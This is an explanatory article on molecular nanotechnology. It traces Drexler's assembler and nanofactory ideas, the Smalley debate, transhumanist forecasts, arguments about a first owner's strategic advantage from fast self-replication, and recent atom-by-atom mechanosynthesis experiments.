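# The strategic role of molecular nanotechnology in transhumanist and AI-risk scenarios

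## What is molecular nanotechnology, and who expected it?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which programmed machines the size of large molecules would place atoms or molecules to build products to an exact atomic design. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 scientific paper and popularized it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central device in his account is the assembler, a molecular machine that its owners could program to build a wide range of structures, possibly including copies of itself. Some later writers prefer the name atomically precise manufacturing.

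No assembler exists. Researchers have become far better at making molecular devices since the 1980s, but through other approaches. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web notebook revised in July 2026, the statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls readily embracing Drexler's book around 1990. He now expects powerful molecular technologies to arrive and to look more like biology than clockwork.

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that whoever first owned assemblers might gain power over everyone else. Writers on AI risk later treated assemblers as a way for a superintelligent AI to act on the physical world. Both arguments depend on Drexler's views about what an assembler could make and how quickly it could copy itself.

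### Chemistry by position

Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid, where heat keeps them tumbling and colliding until some meet at the right angle and with enough energy to react. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed machines that would hold the reacting molecules in position instead. The machine would bring a reactive group to a chosen spot on a workpiece, apply force until the bond formed, and inspect the result. Engineers in the field call this mechanosynthesis. Its advantage is control over where a reaction happens. Suppose a chemist wants to replace exactly one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a rounded molecule. Stirring in another chemical will seldom work, because the hydrogen atoms are too similar for it to react with only the intended one. A machine could pick the right atom by its location.

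Living cells already contain a machine that works partly in this way: the ribosome, which makes proteins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, describes it as the only programmable nanoscale positional assembler then in existence. The ribosome's instructions come on a strand of messenger RNA, which the cell copies from its DNA. Each group of three letters on the strand specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A carrier molecule brings that amino acid into a slot on the ribosome, and the growing protein chain transfers onto it. The ribosome then moves three letters along the strand and ejects the previous carrier, which is now empty. In bacteria, the ribosome is about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. It adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second and gets roughly one in 2,000 wrong.

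An assembler would differ from a ribosome in what it could join and where. A ribosome links twenty kinds of amino acid with one kind of bond, always adding to the end of a chain, which then folds into shape. Drexler's machine would use many different reactive molecules as tools and attach them anywhere on a solid object, so it could build with ceramic, metal or diamond. He did not think it could make everything. As Freitas and Merkle point out, "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and Drexler concedes in his notes to the book that assemblers could not build some possible structures.

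A replicator is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials around it. An assembler is not a replicator by itself, but it becomes part of one when it also has an instruction tape describing the whole system, a reader to turn the tape into arm movements, and supplies of energy and raw material. The ribosome is similarly only part of a replicator, the bacterium, though it is the key component. A bacterial ribosome consists of some 10,600 small molecular units, and at its normal working speed it could link that many in four and a half to twelve minutes. But about two thirds of its mass is RNA, which other machinery in the cell has to make. The time a self-replicating system takes to make as much machinery as it started with is its doubling time, and much of the strategic argument depends on how short that time would be.

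### From protein machines to the nanofactory

The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in a 1959 lecture that ordinary machines might build smaller machines, which would build even smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules. Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed starting with molecules instead. He observed in the 1981 paper that cells already have motors, cables, bearings and pumps made of protein, so an engineer who could design new proteins could build new machines out of them.

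Nobody could then predict how a natural protein would fold, which was the obvious difficulty. Drexler replied that engineers had an easier task than scientists, since they could choose proteins that folded predictably and ignore the rest. There are about 10^1300 possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10^700 behaved predictably, engineers would still have 10^600 to choose from. He accepted that protein machines would be limited, because they need water and moderate temperatures. He proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which could work in a vacuum or in extreme heat or cold. The first step has since been achieved. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) observes that protein design is clearly possible because people have done it. Whether the later steps can follow has long been disputed. Drexler's best-known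 opponent was the chemist Richard Smalley, and the two argued in a published exchange that Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

*Engines of Creation* described how this path could change the world. Drexler described assemblers that would make more assemblers. He argued that they would be fast because an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could therefore swing back and forth about fifty million times as often. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition, also describes disassemblers, which would take an object apart layer by layer and record its structure so that assemblers could copy it.

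Drexler gave as much weight to the nanocomputer, a computer built by molecular nanotechnology and far smaller and more powerful than its predecessors. Even a purely mechanical one, with sliding parts a few atoms wide and a billion bytes of storage, would fit in a box the size of a bacterium. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but in a machine that small they would travel only a millionth of the distance. By his figures, the delay would be a tenth of that in the electronic computers of the day. He thought electronic nanocomputers would be thousands of times faster than those existing computers.

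Drexler made the technical case in his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*. One of its designs is a robot arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, made of about four million atoms. He calculated that it might misplace a molecule only once in 10^15 operations. Another design is for a factory that takes in small organic molecules in solution, then sorts and orients them. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, ten stages of progressively larger machinery join the molecules into larger and larger parts, producing an object of about a kilogram in about an hour.

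This was the beginning of the nanofactory, a contained, fixed system of molecular machines that makes large products and need not replicate in the open. It gradually replaced the free-moving assembler in Drexler's thinking. In *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a Foresight Institute press release for a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix, he explained that the emphasis on self-replication had come from the biological model of 1981 and that manufacturing did not require it. Tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. A machine taken out of a nanofactory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, which also addressed the fear of grey goo, uncontrolled replicators that consume the biosphere.

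The new design still allows exponential growth, however. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* lists another nanofactory among the things a nanofactory could make, with a doubling time for productive capital of days or less. This growth is what matters to anyone worried that one owner could race ahead of everybody else.

### One word, two technologies

Today the word "nanotechnology" usually refers to something other than molecular nanotechnology. Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher, coined it in 1974 for machining to tolerances of a micrometre or less, according to MIT Technology Review. By 1990 it had at least three meanings. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel found the director of a Cornell laboratory using it for chip-making at ever smaller sizes, an MIT chemist for the synthesis of complex organic molecules, and Drexler for self-replicating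 microscopic robots. Drexler replied that chip-making and organic chemistry already had names, and that his subject needed one.

He lost that argument when large public funding arrived. In 1992 he had testified about clean manufacturing before Senator Al Gore's subcommittee, and the historian Patrick McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful* (2005) credits him and his allies with bringing nanotechnology to the attention of American policymakers. But the engineer Mihail Roco, who took up the cause in the mid-1990s, wanted a programme free of what he saw as exaggerated claims. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, defined its field mainly by size. The NIH Bioengineering Consortium's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* reproduces the wording for the 2001 budget, which covers research at the "atomic, molecular, or macromolecular levels" in a range of about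 1 to 100 nanometres. The Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* still gives the same range. Federal agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology by 2004, and McCray wrote in 2005 that the main commercial products so far were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics.

Drexler's supporters came to regard this as a hijacking. Adam Keiper complained in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. The Foresight Institute says, more mildly, that the large majority of the support was aimed elsewhere. The physicist Richard Jones rejects the whole story in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He argues that Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas rather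 than a programme, and that the word "nanotechnology" had always covered several overlapping visions. Jones seems to be right about the history of the word, given Taniguchi and the confusion of 1990, but this doesn't answer Keiper's complaint about the money.

Molecular nanotechnology can be told apart from other nanotechnology by how the maker puts the parts in place. A modern transistor is well under 100 nanometres across and so counts as nanotechnology by size, but it contains tens of thousands of atoms, which chip-makers deposit and etch in bulk without choosing where each one goes. Chip-making is therefore not molecular nanotechnology, and neither is making fine powders, coatings or nanotubes in quantity. Progress in those industries is poor evidence that assemblers are near.

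### The people who expected it

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote the technology and prepare for its dangers. In their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit imagined solar cells as cheap as newspaper and a doctor clearing up a throat cancer with a spray and an injection. They also expected unwelcome advances in weaponry. The institute took an early interest in AI because, once nanofactories had made production cheap, design might be the main remaining cost. Automated engineering software would reduce that cost by designing and testing complex machines with little human work. Nanocomputers would in turn give such software far more computing power, so each technology would speed up the other.

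Discussion was livelier and less respectable among the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that grew around *Extropy*, a magazine Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. Most of them knew one another only through an electronic mailing list. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes describes the list's members as mostly young, well-educated American men with radical libertarian views. The Observer (1995) focused more on their T-shirts, their special handshake and their habit of adopting optimistic new names.

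In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers from the 1990s, Krieger, Forste and colleagues included *Engines of Creation* in their short list of basic books. They looked forward to cheap goods, an end to ageing and disease, the revival of people whose bodies had been frozen at death, and desktop factories that could copy themselves in hours. They also hoped to become uploads. An upload, which some writers call an em, is a software emulation of a particular human brain. They expected molecular nanotechnology to supply the instruments for mapping the brain and the nanocomputers to run the emulation at hundreds or thousands of times the speed of the original.

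Some on the list thought greater intelligence was a more important goal than nanotechnology. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that the "materialist Utopia" was the less important part and that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful. In this line of thought, a superintelligence is an intelligence far above the best humans in virtually every field, and a seed AI is an AI designed to improve itself until it becomes one.

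People who expected such a change called it the Singularity. Krieger and colleagues define the word in two ways, as the period when technological progress is fastest and, following the novelist Vernor Vinge, as the horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future.

The forecasts were confident, and several have already failed. Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers and the changes they brought would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. By 1993 he was predicting remarkable results around 2015, including molecular-sized devices and a million supercomputers in a pocket, according to a *Wired* article in Elon University's archive of predictions. In the Extropian answers, the writer allowed that molecular nanotechnology could take as little as ten years but personally guessed 20 or 25, and even the longest of those periods has now passed.

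The most common guess for the date of the Singularity was about 2035, and the main argument for it was based on computer performance. By this estimate, the brain processes about 10^17 bits per second, while the personal computers that could be bought for the cost of one engineer in 1998 processed about 2 × 10^12 in total, some 50,000 times less. If performance for a given price doubled every two years, the gap would close in about 32 years. This calculation does not involve nanotechnology, but some Extropians thought nanotechnology would bring about the Singularity, and Drexler was reportedly predicting a date much earlier than 2035.

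## Why was the first assembler expected to overturn the balance of power?

Drexler made the military case in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction". He called the first organisation or state to build assemblers the "leading force". He argued that a state in that position could create a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. The argument rests on the claims that assemblers can copy themselves and make almost anything from common materials, and that engineers can have weapon designs ready before the first assembler exists.

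The first assembler was expected to shift power quickly because it could copy itself. A country that invents a better warplane still has to build factories and train workers before it has many planes, but a leading force with an assembler could grow its own industry from a very small start.

If assemblers can make almost anything, this industry can also supply weapons. Drexler told the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* had worked to a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems* and had covered a wider range of possibilities. The military argument therefore comes from the less rigorous book. This probably matters less than it seems to, because a state at war needs weapons, sensors, computers, power supplies and more assemblers, not everything that chemistry allows. Drexler also expected assemblers to extend their own range by making new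 tools.

Nobody could stop the growth with an embargo, because assemblers would need mostly carbon and a few other ordinary elements. A nuclear programme needs uranium and large plants to process it, which other states can watch or bomb. But common materials would help the followers as much as the leader. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, points out that nuclear weapons spread from one country to two in 49 months even though each bomb needed exotic materials.

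The last claim concerns design-ahead, the practice of designing products in detail before the machines that can build them exist. Engineers already know the physical laws that a molecular bearing or motor would have to obey, so they could model a weapon on a computer years before anyone could make it. The leading force would then already have plans on the day of the breakthrough. A state without such plans would have a fast-growing stock of assemblers but could make little with them except more assemblers. Much of the later dispute about the length of the lead concerns how much of the design work could be finished in advance.

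Together, the four claims imply that a small technical lead could become a huge material lead before anyone else caught up. *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, a later essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, argues more bluntly than Drexler did that if only one side had weapons and infrastructure built this way, a war might end very quickly and leave the victor in command of the world.

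### A kilogram that doubles every hour

In an earlier chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler illustrated the growth with a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, there would be more than 68 billion replicators. In less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth, though he added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

A more sober estimate starts with the factory described in *Nanosystems*, which would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of product an hour. Freitas and Merkle reason that it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. After *t* hours, one kilogram of such machinery would have become 2^*t* kilograms, which is about a tonne after ten hours, a thousand tonnes after twenty, and slightly more than a million tonnes after thirty. Half of that final mass would appear in the last hour, and a rival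 who discovered the project at twenty hours would see only about a thousandth of the mass it would reach ten hours later.

Growth could be even faster if each new part started working as soon as it was finished. The machinery's mass would then multiply by about 2.7 every hour instead of 2, and would pass a million tonnes in about 21 hours.

Energy would be the first obstacle. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere, and much of its physics applies equally to a factory. It uses Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. At that rate, the kilogram that doubles every hour would draw about 15 terawatts (trillion watts) by its thirtieth hour and 30 an hour later. Humanity used about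 12 terawatts in 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999).

The total energy needed is less of an obstacle than the rate, since building the whole million tonnes would take only as much as the world used in two to three hours of 1998. The leading force would have to spread the work over a longer period. Suppose it could spare ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The machinery could double every hour until it needed all of this power, after 18 or 19 hours, when it would weigh about 360 tonnes. From then on it would grow by 360 tonnes an hour, and it would take nearly four months to reach a million tonnes.

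The assemblers could build solar panels to get round this, but the panels would take up a lot of land. Freitas puts visible sunlight at 100 to 400 watts per square metre at noon on a cloudless day. Even with perfectly efficient panels, a million tonnes of machinery would need between 70,000 and 280,000 square kilometres of them to double in an hour. The lower figure is about the area of the Republic of Ireland, and the higher is slightly less than the area of Italy.

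These estimates might be too pessimistic by a factor of a thousand. Freitas and Merkle give a range of 0.1 to 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the low figure assumes processes that waste almost no energy. A bacterium growing on sugar needs about 48 megajoules per kilogram. At 0.1, a million tonnes of machinery could double in an hour on 28 gigawatts, which a large country could supply. But in 2000 Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient, and he expected early machines to be wasteful.

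Delivering feedstock would be a bigger problem than finding it. The classic designs use eight elements. Carbon is plentiful, with at least ten trillion tonnes in the world's coal alone. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8 per cent of the designs by weight but only 0.2 per cent of living matter. Freitas estimates that a replicator feeding on plants and animals might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself while it gathered enough sulphur. At that pace the thirty doublings would take about seven weeks. A state could buy sulphur, but each doubling would consume at least as much purified feedstock as the machinery already weighed, and chemical plants and railways could not double their capacity every hour unless the assemblers rebuilt them too.

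Nearly all the energy would end up as heat. Freitas calculates how much machinery could run at full speed before it warmed the Earth's surface to an average of 27 °C. Scaled to hourly doubling, his limit is about two billion tonnes, which the original kilogram would reach in about 41 hours. That is far more machinery than anyone would need for a war, so the global heat limit would not protect the leading force's rivals. To stay below 27 °C after that, each doubling would have to take about twice as long as the one before. Local heat would become a problem much sooner. A million tonnes of machinery doubling in an hour on a site ten kilometres square would have to shed about 200 times as much heat as direct sunlight brings to the same area.

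Physical limits therefore rule out the most dramatic version of the argument, in which one country fills with weapons over a weekend, but much of the argument survives. Less than a day after starting from a kilogram, the ten-gigawatt state in the example above would be producing the weight of six heavy tanks every hour. Drexler's qualification of "overnight" already allowed for some delay.

### What a bomb cannot do

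In 1986, Drexler thought assemblers would be different in kind from nuclear weapons, which had already upset the balance of power. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city, but it cannot be used to watch the people who live there, seize the place intact or govern it afterwards. Drexler observed that even a ruthless police force has no use for nuclear weapons but plenty for listening devices, drugs and assassins. Molecular machines and AI systems could do this subtler work, so their owner could hope to control a territory and not merely threaten it.

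This difference affects the incentive to strike first. A state that wins a nuclear war may inherit ruins, and it risks retaliation. *Policy and Prospects*, a Foresight Institute chapter, describes one imaginable future, not a forecast, in which Japan, Europe and the United States compete to develop the technology in secret. Their strategists are shaken by war games in which they keep finding ways for the most advanced power to make a "safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents at once. Some of these moves kill nobody. Defences against them seem possible in principle but not in time. Against older weapons, the leader has a thousandfold cost advantage in making military equipment, and even a leak-proof missile shield looks practical. The chapter doesn't spell out what any of the moves would be, which is a serious gap because a first owner facing nuclear-armed rivals would need to disarm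 them before they could respond. Whether rivals who both had the technology would deter each other is a separate question.

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Foresight conference in 1995 that molecular manufacturing had even greater potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Stanford FSI's *Nano-tech* reports that he also worried that clumsy regulation might hold back commercial work while those who ignored the rules gained an "irrevocable advantage". His speech shows that the argument had reached people with military experience, but it is not evidence that assemblers would copy themselves quickly.

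### States that no longer need their people

Drexler warned about what a government might do to its own population. Rulers have always depended on people to grow food, make goods, pay taxes and fight, so even tyrants have had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive and working. This dependence has also given subjects some bargaining power, because they can strike, desert or refuse to shoot.

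Assemblers could take over manufacturing, and advanced AI could replace engineers, scientists and administrators. Together they could produce robots to do the remaining work, including soldiering. Drexler warned that a state with both technologies would no longer have to control its people, because it could discard them. He thought the outcome would depend on whether the state existed to serve its people or the reverse.

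The argument is that governments would lose a restraint, not that they would gain a motive to mistreat their citizens. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may still care about them, or answer to them through courts and elections. In a review published by Foresight International, the futures scholar Richard Slaughter complained that Drexler's book relied on an outdated view of geopolitics, so that "the politics are static, the technology rips ahead". He also thought Drexler had assumed the technology was inevitable without arguing for it, which left readers to discuss only how to guide it. He has a point, because if assemblers are certain to arrive, the urgent question is who gets them first, and a race looks like the natural response. Someone who thought governments could decide not to build them would start with a different question. But Slaughter doesn't explain how a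 state could be sure that its rivals had also decided not to build them, and this worry drives Drexler's argument.

### Why assemblers came with AI

Drexler treated assemblers and AI as a pair from the beginning. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines well before the one on military danger, and chapter 11 describes how assemblers and AI could each raise a state's military power by orders of magnitude.

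Assemblers and advanced AI would each be less useful without the other. A state with assemblers but no advanced AI would run short of designs, and at six tanks' worth of equipment an hour it would soon run out of trained crews. A state with advanced AI but no assemblers would accumulate new designs while ordinary factories took months or years to build them. Design software would also be very useful to the small extremist groups that obtain a primitive assembler in a scenario from *Policy and Prospects*.

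The argument that rulers could discard people depends even more on AI. With assemblers alone, a dictator could do without factory workers but would still need engineers, police and officers, any of whom might turn against the regime.

### Doubling time against lead time

The argument depends most on fast self-copying, one of its four claims about assemblers. It would still mostly hold if the other three were partly wrong. Assemblers that could make only a thousand kinds of product might still make a formidable army, and if they needed an unusual ingredient, a careful state could stockpile it. Incomplete designs would delay the weapons but not the growth of the machinery that would eventually build them. Slow copying would undermine the whole argument, because a small lead would stay small.

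Whether replication is too slow depends on how soon rivals catch up and how much machinery there is at the start. The example above begins with a kilogram of working machinery, but the first assembler would be a single device. Freitas estimates that the simplest free-standing assembler would contain about 70 million atoms. Starting from one that size, it would take about 59 doublings to reach a kilogram. The table ignores all limits on energy, feedstock and heat.

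| Doubling time | From one kilogram to a million tonnes (30 doublings) | From one assembler to a million tonnes (89 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 8 hours | 25 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 4 days |
| 1 day | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 week | 7 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | 2½ years | 7½ years |

*Policy and Prospects* describes a race in which Europe builds its own assembler soon after Japan, and the United States follows a year later. To turn a one-year lead into a million tonnes, the leader would need a doubling time of about twelve days if it began with a kilogram, or about four days if it began with a single assembler. With a doubling time of a month, a kilogram would grow to only about four tonnes in a year.

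The same scenario suggests that the first assemblers would be slow. Japan's second-generation machines make small quantities of devices, some of which are useful even at a hundred dollars per molecule, while machines that could make them for less than a trillionth of a dollar are still on the drawing board. The first state to build an assembler might therefore not be the first to build one fast enough to matter. Investors might not even fund improvements to slow machines. Freitas and Merkle point out that an investor would have to pay skilled operators for 2 to 20 years while a slow replicator grew, and would then own an ageing and perhaps obsolete factory. By contrast, a replicator with a doubling time of 1,000 seconds could increase its capacity a millionfold in under six hours.

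If assemblers copied themselves slowly, they would still be an important industrial technology, but their owner would take years to grow rich and well armed, and other states would have time to copy the technology, steal it or bargain over it. Slow copying would weaken Drexler's warning about the leading force more than his warning about unwanted citizens, because a state that took thirty years to replace its workers and soldiers would still no longer need them at the end, whether or not it had built the first assembler.

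## What would it take to build an assembler, and how close is anyone?

Nobody has built an assembler or come close. The most advanced work is at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Since December 2025, its researchers have reported using single molecules as tools to pull chosen atoms off a silicon surface and to attach pairs of carbon atoms to it. The largest carbon pattern they have shown contains 18 atoms, whereas Freitas's simplest free-standing assembler would contain about 70 million. The experiments still matter because prominent chemists had doubted that anyone could do reliable chemistry this way.

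### What the machine would need

An assembler needs tools that put atoms where its owner wants them. A chapter of *Unbounding the Future* on the Foresight Institute's website describes how such tools might work through a tour of an imaginary factory based on ideas from 1990. Each robot arm holds a replaceable tool that works like a single-shot staple gun, with a handle at one end and a few atoms at the other. The arm presses the tool against the workpiece until the atoms bond, draws the empty tool back through a tube in its center, and receives a loaded one. It does this about a million times a second.

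The arm also has to hold still. Heat makes every molecule vibrate, and a tool that strays at the wrong moment will bond its atoms in the wrong place. If the arm behaves like a spring, it typically wanders by √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is the temperature, *s* is the arm's stiffness and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, compared with the roughly 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Such an arm would be 0.14 nanometres out of place along a given line about three times in a trillion, but an arm half as stiff would be that far out nearly once in a million. The arms in the 1990 design are therefore short and thick, and the chapter gives their error rate as one in a trillion.

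A factory can tolerate more errors if it inspects its parts. If it built a 70-million-atom assembler in one go, adding one atom at a time, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of a flawless machine. The factory in the chapter instead builds blocks of about a million atoms, tests each one and uses only the good ones. With one error in a million steps, 37 per cent of the blocks would be perfect, which is wasteful but workable. With ten errors in a million steps, only one block in 22,000 would be perfect. These figures are stricter than necessary, since some flaws would do no harm. Cells can tolerate the ribosome's one mistake per 2,000 amino acids because their parts are small, and a protein of 400 amino acids still comes out perfect about four times in five.

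To copy itself, an assembler would also need to perform every reaction required to make its parts, including its tools. A machine that could only add carbon to carbon could not make a tool with germanium in its tip. Its owner would have to get those tools another way, and their supply would limit how fast the machines could multiply.

Raw material would reach the factory as a liquid containing a mix of small molecules. In the 1990 design, rotors in the wall of a pipe have pockets that each fit only one kind of molecule. The rotors pass the molecules they catch to moving belts, which press them together until they react, in one case at the pressure halfway to the centre of the Earth. After several such steps, the belts deliver loaded tools to the arms. Electric motors drive the arms, and the chapter acknowledges that they would draw a lot of power and shed a lot of heat. The computer controlling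 each arm would be bigger than the arm itself. For a factory with a single product, the chapter recommends fixed machinery in which everything moves on belts at a constant speed.

Finally, the owner would need a way to build objects of useful size from molecules. As in the *Nanosystems* factory, larger and larger machines would join the parts in stages. If every stage joined a thousand pieces, ten stages would be enough for a car, because 1,000^10 is 10^30 and a car contains fewer atoms than that.

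There are two main proposals for building the first assembler. Drexler's 1981 proposal starts with engineered proteins that work in water and uses them to build stiffer machines. The other uses a scanning-probe microscope as a crude first assembler arm. The microscope moves a fine tip over a surface with a precision smaller than an atom. The two routes could be combined, and in his 2003 exchange with Smalley, Drexler proposed building the early machines in solution by self-assembly and "perhaps scanning probes", then using them to build machines with better control.

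### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The MIT chemist Robert Silby complained in 1990 that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, when real molecules vibrate and bend. Stiff arms would solve this problem if someone could build them. Garfinkel, who reported Silby's comment, raised two further problems. A lone atom would stick to the arm that picked it up, and getting it off might take more energy than the machine had. The machine also couldn't see atoms, because only X-rays have wavelengths short enough to show them, and it could neither produce nor focus X-rays.

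Drexler replied that assemblers would usually handle small reactive groups of atoms rather than lone atoms. They would bring each group to within a tenth of a nanometre of the right position, and a chemical reaction would then add one or several atoms to the workpiece. The arms in the 1990 design work blind, following instructions and leaving inspection until the block is finished.

Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), made the best-known version of the objection in *Scientific American* in 2001. Many atoms near a forming bond move at once. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each of them and that the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to a finger might not come off at its destination.

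In the exchange that Baum introduced in 2003, Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers and did not need them. The atoms in a reactive molecule are bonded to their neighbours, which hold them in place during the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley agreed about enzymes, which the Foresight Institute took as a concession, but he thought the comparison weakened Drexler's case. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine with the same limitation could not make anything that water would destroy. Nor could it make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. Smalley wrote that if Drexler wanted to do equally subtle chemistry without water, he would have to explain how.

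Drexler replied that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical positioners would bring molecules together, and the factory could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until they were supposed to react. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reactive group could reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or catalyst. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the tool, the position or the target.

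Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he expected it to be the wrong one most of the time. He thought the combinations that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list", while an assembler would need many.

Smalley's claim about water was the weaker of these two arguments. Drexler had pointed out that chemists already made diamond and semiconductors by depositing them from a vapour. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. The New Atlantis went further, saying that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That was too generous, because Drexler had no experiments to show that the list of reliable reactions was long, only calculations that Smalley did not believe.

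Others doubted that the whole machine would work even if its chemistry did. In remarks that the Foresight Institute collected in 2000, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides pointed out that nobody could build a self-replicating robot of any size, so it made no sense to talk of building one at the nanometre scale. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks saw no evidence that a non-biological machine that small could manage its energy supply, copy a description of itself, or avoid being torn apart by the matter around it.

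Foresight replied that the chemists were attacking a proposal nobody had made and judging a future technology by what was possible at the time. This is a fair answer to Whitesides but not to Brooks, whose doubts concern parts of the machine that somebody would have to design and test. A sealed factory with no loose molecules inside would ease his worry about surrounding matter, but its internal surfaces could still stick to one another. Drexler conceded the larger point when he told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects could not produce molecular manufacturing. He thought it would take a planned engineering effort, with teams developing parts that fitted together.

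### From sliding atoms to bonding them

Scientists began moving single atoms around 1990 with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle so close to a surface that electrons leak across the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so a computer can map the surface atom by atom as the needle moves. Scientists first positioned xenon atoms on nickel, where the atoms rest loosely and are easy to slide.

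Breaking and making strong bonds took longer. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) recount in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* how researchers learned to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the microscope's needle. A gas then reacts with the exposed spots. Researchers have used this method to make single-atom transistors. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and precise placement has worked for only a few substances, including phosphorus and arsenic.

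The needle was another problem because its last few atoms take part in any reaction, and researchers seldom know how they are arranged. Touching the surface can rearrange them, so someone trying to repeat a reaction may unknowingly be using a different tool each time.

Barrera and the other CBN researchers solved this by swapping the two sides. Their moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each molecule has a rigid cage, three legs that bond to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. As the probe passes over, every upright molecule produces an image of the probe's flat end, so the researchers can use one molecule to carry out a reaction and another to inspect the result.

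They first used these molecules to remove hydrogen, at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. They raised the voltage to knock off the iodine, lined up the exposed carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, and set the voltage to zero so that no current would flow. Then they moved the surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer together and drew them apart. If nothing had changed, they tried again 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the example they describe, the hydrogen came away at 0.35 nanometres. The energy barrier to the transfer is initially about 1.2 electronvolts, far too high for the atom to cross at that temperature. The barrier shrinks to zero as the gap closes, and the atom moves to the carbon because it has about 2 electronvolts less energy there. The procedure worked in 27 of 28 trials.

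Adding atoms was the harder test, because the tool had to release them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed two hydrogen atoms, one on either side of a trough in the silicon, leaving two reactive spots. They then brought up a tool carrying an exposed pair of carbon atoms, and one carbon bonded to the first spot. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool broke. By their calculations, the other carbon then folded down onto the second spot.

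Placing a pair of carbon atoms on the surface worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. In their longest test, they built two of these chains side by side. Adding a second pair beside the first succeeded 71 times out of 73, lengthening one of the pairs 45 times out of 49, and lengthening the other 27 times out of 32. At these rates, all four steps would produce the intended eight atoms about 70 per cent of the time if no mistakes were corrected. The most common identified failure, in nine of the 351 attempts across all four steps, was that the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom.

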